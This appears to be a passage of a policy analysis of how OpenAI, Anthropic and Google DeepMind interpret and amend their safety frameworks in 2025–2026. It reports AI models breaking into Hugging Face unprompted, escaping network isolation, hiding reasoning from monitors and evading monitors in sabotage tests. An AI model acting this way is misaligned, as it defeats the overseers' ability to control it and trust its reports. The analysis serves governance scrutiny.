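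OpenAI was slow to make the clarification it had promised. The Preparedness Framework calls for a review at least once a year, so one would have been due by April 2026, although a review need not lead to a new version. In August OpenAI was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document largely dating from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, almost seven months after the note, the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

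In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards, including testing alignment and monitoring behavior during internal deployment. The safeguards it describes may be better than those the company had in February, but describing current practice does not amend the framework.

The note meets the test for a new rule because it filled a gap, or at least a disputed gap, without going through the amendment procedure. It is less certain that the note became a precedent. When OpenAI later released GPT-5.4 Thinking, another model with safeguards for High cyber capability, it wrote that its cyber safety approach built on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. The new system card again had a section on misalignment and internal deployment. This shows that OpenAI reused the approach, but not that it relied on the same condition.

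Events at OpenAI that summer gave the critics more reason to distrust the substitute tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Because this was a different model, its failures do not prove that the judgment about GPT-5.3-Codex was wrong, but they show that a model could pass OpenAI's tests and still misbehave when it worked for long periods inside the company.

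OpenAI had said in February that the safeguards were unnecessary because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. After the July breach, Johnston applied the same reasoning to the models that attacked Hugging Face. They had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". A spokesperson said only that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

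## OpenAI's "Critical" level, from the July 2026 breach to Astra's release

In February, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the wording of a safeguard for the level below "Critical". For the Critical level itself, the Preparedness Framework defines the cyber capability but does not list the safeguards that a model needs. Instead, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI had to specify those standards in the summer of 2026, while it was developing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at this level.

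### What OpenAI left blank

Suppose the archive's policy told the trustees to close the reading room if a manuscript of exceptional value arrived, and to keep the room closed until they had specified how to protect the manuscript. The trustees would know to close the room, but not whether a glass case would be enough or they also needed a guard.

Leaving a blank like this is reasonable when the drafters know too little to fill it. In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical, and it admitted that many of the High techniques needed more research. It wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This was a forecast, so OpenAI did not break a promise when the forecast turned out to be wrong. The halt was there in case a model reached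 Critical before the update.

The framework's general test is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI did not define how small the risk must be.

It was also unclear whether the halt covered only the model that had reached the level or its successors as well. The halt could start when a model reached the level, or only when OpenAI concluded that it had. OpenAI also didn't say whether it had to write the new standard into the framework or could specify it elsewhere.

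OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, its separate document on legal compliance, on 28 May 2026, after the February dispute. The document still left the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework incomplete.

### Whether the breach crossed the threshold

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nolan reported that two models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI later wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

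A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Several outside experts thought the breach showed this level of ability. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that "a plain reading of it would say yes". Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation, and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold.

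Johnston also gave the best argument against his own reading. "Of all severity levels" may mean that a model has to find the most serious flaws, such as ones that let an attacker control the core of an operating system. It was unclear whether the flaws in the July breach were that serious. The first description also requires success in "many" systems, which a single incident can hardly prove.

But the phrase about severity appears only in the first description, and the breach looks more like the second. The agents were taking a test and broke into another company that no one had chosen as their target. People could still argue about whether the attack was "novel" and the target "hardened". The column describing the associated risk supports the critics' reading, because it includes the hacking of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents compromised parts of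 its internal research systems. In February, OpenAI had used the risk column to work out what the safeguards column required. Reading the threshold the same way would bring the breach close to the danger the drafters described.

OpenAI rejected this conclusion only by implication. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. It did not explain in either post why the breach fell short of Critical. It did stress that Astra had not taken part in the breach.

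### A halt in parts

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. In February it had been unable to rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and had treated that model as High. Treating Astra as Critical in the same way would have meant halting development. Instead, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

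On 18 August, OpenAI described wider pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

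| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It might be Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls |
| 18 August | It might be Critical | Kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new conclusion announced | Restarted a large run |
| 1 September | It was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Still held back some small experimental runs |
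| 3 September | The same | Released Astra |

OpenAI did not use the word "halt" in any of its four posts of 7 and 18 August and 1 and 3 September. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)" after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In practice, then, OpenAI halted the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest.

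That is a loose reading of "halt", but it is stricter than the text in one respect. Read literally, the text ends the halt once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, even if nobody has installed them. OpenAI kept workloads paused until they complied. It also had a practical reason not to stop everything, since staff cannot test whether safeguards work on a model without running it. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

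This reason applies less easily to the large training run. OpenAI had held the run back while it set higher safety and security requirements for runs on future versions of Astra. It restarted the run once those requirements were in place, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. When it made the announcement, the company could therefore say it had already specified the safeguards. The framework clearly requires a halt only when a model is Critical and the standard is missing, and OpenAI never publicly treated both as true of Astra at the same time.

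### What counted as Critical, and as safe enough

OpenAI based the designation on tests and on assessments led by unnamed experts, either outside or internal. In those assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and gained full administrative control of the operating system. This is close to the deep access that Johnston thought the threshold might require. But OpenAI did not say which of the two descriptions Astra met, or whether two kinds of system count as "many".

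At the top of the same post, OpenAI summarized the threshold without the words "of all severity levels", though it gave the full text further down. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) used a similar summary without the full text. A summary for general readers can reasonably be shorter, but if OpenAI's staff came to use it as the working definition, more models would count as Critical even though nobody had amended the threshold.

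Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wanted protection against people misusing it and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that detects them, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. To guard against unauthorized actions, it relied mainly on alignment training, along with software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

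In OpenAI's published results, Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In simulations based on the July incident, run without production safeguards, Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what result would be good enough. Out of 1,000 requests like those in the first test, about 85 would get past Astra's refusals, compared with 410 for Sol. Whether 85 is acceptable depends on how many of them the other safeguards would catch and how much harm the rest could do. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. They may have done so internally, but unless OpenAI publishes the thresholds, outsiders can see only that Astra did better than Sol. Doing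 better than Sol is a low standard for a Critical model, since Sol was one of the models in the breach and OpenAI had rated it only High.

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitoring software reads. When testers told Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI said that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. So it accepted a weakness in one layer of protection partly because another layer had improved. The framework lets OpenAI combine safeguards in this way, but has no rule for how much one must improve to make up for a loss in another.

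The controls on development were more exact. Under the rules OpenAI described on 18 August, software monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

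It is less clear who decided that all this was sufficient. The post of 1 September says "we believe", and neither it nor the overview two days later mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board. Under the framework, the group should have assessed the safeguards and leadership should have made the decision. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the group's advice, and the two posts do not show whether the group recommended the release, set conditions or had doubts.

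### The rewrite

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported this as a rewrite already in progress. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) added chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's plan to update the framework before any model became Critical also depended on predicting what its models could do.

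On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now thought developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices", though it was unclear whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

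OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its practice had moved beyond the August rules. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post, says OpenAI no longer connected its frontier models' training environments to the live internet. The company had also built Control Room, a system that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

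According to the same report, on 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This pause was closer to a halt than OpenAI's response to finding that Astra might be Critical, although the company was responding to an incident rather than to the threshold.

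There is thus no new text to compare with the posts. The monitoring rule already works as new policy by the test used for the other bodies. It settles what the framework left open, it covers future models, and OpenAI adopted it without amending the framework. OpenAI could fairly answer that the framework delegated this task by telling the company to specify a standard, but the rule-maker was then delegating to itself. An amendment would at least have required the Safety Advisory Group to review the proposed wording, and the framework does not require that review for a separate standard.

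### Filling a gap or approving a finished model

The case for OpenAI is that it could not have written a good standard much earlier. In April 2025 it had no Critical model to study, and a detailed rule might have required the wrong protections. The simulations based on the July breach, for instance, could not have existed before it. Once the problem arose, OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra within a day and accepted delays and heavy use of computing power. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasons in *Chenery* when it let the SEC set a standard in the case that raised the problem.

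But OpenAI had foreseen its problem. It had written the threshold and expected to complete the rule in time, then had almost 16 months before it announced its doubts about Astra. It had a further warning in February, when it released a model it treated as High. The cases also differ in who gained from the new standard. The SEC's took profits from the company's managers, while OpenAI's allowed OpenAI to release its own product two days later.

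In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that its promises about safety were deceptive, according to the Associated Press. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

The generous reading fits the controls on development better than it fits the release. OpenAI published specific controls on 18 August and restarted the large training run ten days later, so there was a public standard that the run could have failed to meet. The escape in September suggests that the controls were inadequate, but OpenAI had at least set them in advance. For the release, it published its account of the required protections, the main test results and its favorable conclusion in a single post, so nobody outside the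 company could have known beforehand which result would have kept Astra from the public. Astra may have been safe enough to release, but a standard announced with the decision could do little to limit it.

OpenAI has since argued for setting the requirement in advance. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested that the first threshold prioritize how well people can monitor a model, the one area where OpenAI had reported that Astra was worse than Sol.

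## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: changing the text and deciding what it covers

OpenAI changed what its safety framework required without changing the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, more often changes the text. It amended its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 and publicly logged each change. Google DeepMind has also published new versions of its framework, but its best-known dispute was about whether an "experimental" launch counted as a release.

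### Who reads and who amends at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assigns one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer oversees how staff carry out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports of violations, and proposes changes to the policy.

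Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

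The chief executive and the officer also propose amendments, which the board approves "in consultation with" the trust. The board must therefore vote for any change, whereas OpenAI's leadership can amend its framework unless OpenAI's board steps in. The trust has no veto. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

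This procedure protects the policy's text better than its meaning. Suppose a clause could mean anything from 4 to 8 on the ten-point scale from the first section. The officer and the chief executive prefer 4, and the board prefers 7. If the officer reads the clause as 4, the board cannot change the reading to 7 through the policy's own procedure, because only the officer and the chief executive propose amendments. The board would have to use its general authority over the chief executive.

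### A narrower standard, eight days early

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 included a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run the model without Anthropic's filters.

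Anthropic had amended that standard eight days earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the standard, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. A new footnote counted insiders as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the model weights. The standard no longer had to stop an engineer with that access from selling the weights.

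Anthropic called this a "minor revision". In the changelog, it argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For the risks from automated AI research, it said the main worry was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not require theft.

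The argument about filters is reasonable, but the one about employees is about the wrong people, because one thief could publish the weights and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without filters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, objected mainly to the timing. He accused Anthropic of lowering the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic had revised the policy six weeks before without making this change, so it either noticed the problem late or noticed it because the standard was about to apply.

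Anthropic could instead have kept the March wording, admitted any shortfall and described its temporary measures. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it then stood, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. It is not publicly known whether its security would have fallen short of the March wording, and the amendment made that question irrelevant.

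### When the tests ran out

Version 2.1 had also set two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic at first relied largely on automated tests, such as asking a model to speed up a piece of software. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so well on most of these tests that they could no longer help rule out that it had reached the threshold, so Anthropic turned to its staff. It had already asked 18 employees who made heavy use of its programming tool about Claude Opus 4.5, for that model's system card in November 2025. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. For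 Opus 4.6 it asked 16, and none thought that three months of better tools would make the model a replacement. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

The employees knew the work and had used the models for months, so their opinion is evidence. But there were few of them, they worked for the company whose release depended on the answer, and their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that they were not measuring the same thing. The wording also made it easy to answer "no", because a model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job but could not manage a project for a week would not "fully" automate the job.

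Anthropic acknowledged much of this on 10 February 2026. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic was doing much of what the threshold would have required while maintaining that it did not apply. This was a better response to doubt than that of OpenAI, which in the same month treated weak evidence of autonomy as a reason to do without a safeguard.

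Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research. The new policy still preserved some of the old duty by requiring regular Risk Reports that cover sabotage.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

The same rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped the policy's central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready.

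Anthropic argued that the change addressed a collective-action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

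The current version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its AI research threshold.

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
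| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards, or unclear evidence | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last row describes the usual situation in a competitive industry, where developers know little about each other's unreleased models. So the old promise still applies, but mainly in conditions that Anthropic will rarely be able to confirm.

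In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defense of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Some readers said they had got this impression from Anthropic. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it, and had told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He also thanked the company for saying so in advance.

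Karnofsky is right that the text allowed the change, since a policy with an amendment clause is not a commitment to keep the same terms. But the critics are right that people relied on the policy, which partly influenced where they chose to work and which laws they supported. American courts weigh this kind of reliance when an agency abandons a position. Anthropic also changed the policy before it had to, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge until the pledge required it to act, but a rewrite at that point would have looked like an excuse.

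### Rewording a threshold as it came near

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next four and a half months.

| In force from (2026) | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 29 April | 3.2 | Let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports; required its approval of the reviewers |
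| 26 May | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July | 3.4 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited the guarantee of fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.2 gave the trust a new power. Version 3.4 gave the public more notice of redactions but guaranteed fewer employees access to the full text.

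The threshold for AI research changed most. In February it referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, or that models were improving twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the second meaning, which is harder to reach because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Since progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring a year's gain. If developers normally make models nine times more effective in a year, they would have to make them 81 times more effective to meet the threshold.

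Anthropic's accounts of this amendment differ. On its policy page, it said that neither main update significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it said that the update to the threshold made "some substantive changes" so the text would better reflect its "underlying intent".

The July revision dealt with a different gap. Suppose an index of model ability rose by at most 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so the index would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still rises by 10. AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. The rate now has to be double both the earlier maximum and the rate without AI, which in this example means 20 points a year.

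Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady trend is a reason to expect the trend to continue. That is a sensible aim, but half the progress of a company in this position would already come from AI, which is a risk in itself if people stop understanding the work. As in May 2025, the timing made the change look worse. It took effect on 8 July, and the assessment of the models Anthropic had a week later turned out to be close.

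### Met by expectation

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

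The public learned of this because Anthropic had given the private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed".

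METR also examined more recent work, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarized the results. Since October 2025, scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The gap between those numbers is a reason for caution about the previous winter's staff surveys, because people's sense of their own speed is a poor measure of how fast the models are improving.

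Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster.

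Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its judgment on the threshold changed between versions of its prospectus. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not by those it already had. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

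Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it observes *or expects*. The rule is good because benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts Anthropic has not published. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The determination also exposed a new gap. Anthropic's promises to delay apply when it has a "highly capable" model or will "imminently develop" one, and it must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. In November the company concluded that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold but its newest released model had not. On a strict reading, no model is highly capable yet, so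 neither the promises to delay nor the review requirement applies. On a broader reading, a company that expects future models to double the pace is about to have a highly capable one, so the promises to delay already apply if competitors are in the position described in the table above. The officer has to choose between these readings, and Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

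Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report relaying the Financial Times, said on 19 November that Anthropic had announced, the day before its stock-market debut, that it had activated part of the policy. Anthropic had finished at least one of the measures it planned for this threshold, which was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal for its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of target.

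### Google DeepMind's councils and the "experimental" launch

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff also set an alert threshold below each level to allow time to prepare.

Under the February 2025 version of the framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve a response plan. The framework named three possible bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An "and/or" in the list left open which of them had to decide. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, also reviewed how staff were carrying out the framework. All three councils are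 internal, so, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's leadership controls both the text and the bodies that interpret it.

If a model had reached a critical level, one of these bodies had to accept a safety case for it before "general availability". That wording could allow earlier launches without an accepted safety case, and Google used a similar distinction to explain why it had not published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

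Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 as "experimental" and within days offered it to anyone with a free Gemini account. It did not publish a model card, the report that describes a model's tests and limits. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company regarded the launch as experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model's safety.

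Google's duty to publish came more from promises it had made to governments than from its own framework. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all significant new public model releases. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it and other developers promised to be open about how they handled severe risks. Whether Google was late depended on when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released.

Google's reading has some merit, because developers use early launches to find faults, and a report on a model they are still changing may soon be out of date. But what people can do with a model depends on whether they can use it, and anyone could use this one. Google also chose the label and how long to keep it, so it could postpone the duty as long as it liked. Its explanation did not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available for weeks and had no card either.

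Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental launch and 62 days before the model became generally available on 17 June. The card was late by the definition of Google's critics, who counted the experimental launch as a release, but early by Google's own, which counted only general availability. The first version was six pages long and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version, published after people had been using the model for weeks, disclosed that it had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

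In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the public understands it, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

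Google does not seem to have made the excuse a lasting rule. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as a "preview", also short of general availability, but published a model card at launch and a separate report under the framework. It launched Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview in February 2026, again with a card. By the test used for the other bodies, its March 2025 reading filled a gap but did not become a precedent. Google had also openly amended the framework in September 2025, adding a level for models that could manipulate people at large scale and extending reviews to some large internal deployments. Those amendments did not settle when a public launch counts as a release, so its improved practice is a habit rather than a written rule.

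### What outsiders can learn

Anyone can compare versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, see which insiders the security standard stopped covering, and count the days until the standard applied. Anthropic provided the earlier text, the date and a reason that critics could challenge. Google's distinction became public because a reporter asked about a missing document. Before that, a reader of Google's promises would have assumed that a model used by millions of people counted as released.

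Anthropic's amendment of 14 May also applied only to what came after it, whereas Google's explanation excused a launch that had already happened. OpenAI was more open than Google here, because it published its "ambiguous" note with the model.

Publishing an amendment does not guarantee that people will understand it. Anthropic put the exclusion of insiders in a footnote and called it minor, and most readers would not have known that it was about to matter. A company that amends its policy openly also continues to interpret it. Anthropic's most important judgments on AI research, in February and November 2026, were about whether a threshold covered the facts, and comparing versions of the policy cannot show whether those judgments were right.

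Quietly reinterpreting a policy without changing its text may have one advantage, because critics can still quote the original words. The members of parliament could still hold Google to "public releases". After February 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer contained a pledge to pause, so critics could accuse the company of withdrawing the pledge but not of breaking it.

### When amendment stops binding

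Mowshowitz concluded that version 3.0 is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and that "the central principle is trust" because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The point applies to any policy whose author can rewrite it, but some policies are easier to rewrite than others.

Suppose a policy requires safeguards of 7 on the ten-point scale and the company's leaders would prefer 5. If they can amend the policy without any trouble, they will, and outsiders can learn from the text only what the leaders currently want. If the board time, staff anger or bad press from an amendment would be as bad for them as three unwanted points of safeguards, they will comply. The policy binds them only when the trouble of amending it outweighs the gain.

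Frequent amendment can reduce the attention each change receives. Newspapers covered the rewrite of February 2026 widely, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called it a dramatic shift, but few outsiders notice a fourth revision in five months. The number of amendments matters less than when they are made and whether they strengthen or weaken the policy. Correcting an unclear definition a year before any model comes near it does the public little harm, and an amendment that gives the trust more power makes later changes harder to hide. A policy no longer constrains a company that waits to see which requirement a coming model will miss and then relaxes that requirement.

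Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. It narrowed the security standard eight days before applying it and revised the AI research threshold a week before a close decision. But it also installed ASL-3 safeguards, wrote sabotage reports before any threshold required them, and eventually declared that the revised threshold had been met. It was selling shares at the time, and the news could have alarmed investors or attracted them. According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, claimed that Anthropic was telling investors its ability to automate research was a competitive advantage.

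The next amendment will be a harder test. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in November that Anthropic was considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. If the update defines "highly capable", Anthropic will do so after concluding that its progress has crossed the threshold, and knowing roughly which of its models each wording would cover.

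## Who outside an AI developer can say what its safety policy means

Anthropic's own officer will decide what the company's definition of "highly capable" requires, whatever that definition is. Outsiders can criticize such decisions, but until recently they had few legal ways to challenge them. In January 2026, a California law began requiring large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union regulates the same companies differently, and some developers have volunteered for outside checks.

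How much an outside check can do about a doubtful reading of a safety policy depends on whether it binds the developer to the policy's text and whether the developer must publish and explain changes. It also depends on who settles disagreements about meaning and what happens to a developer that misreads the policy.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

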